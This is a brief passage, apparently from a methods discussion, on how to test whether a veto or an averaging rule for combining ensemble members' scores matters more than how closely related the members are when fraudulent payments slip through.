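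A test of whether the combination rule determines masking would compare a veto with an average of the members' scores, after adjusting both to refuse the same share of harmless payments. Comparing a veto with a rule that needs only one approval would prove little, because the veto will always stop more fraud if the members sometimes disagree. If switching between the veto and the average changed the amount of fraud approved by more than switching from the most closely related pairs to the most distant ones, the choice of rule would matter more than ancestry, at least for this kind of defect.
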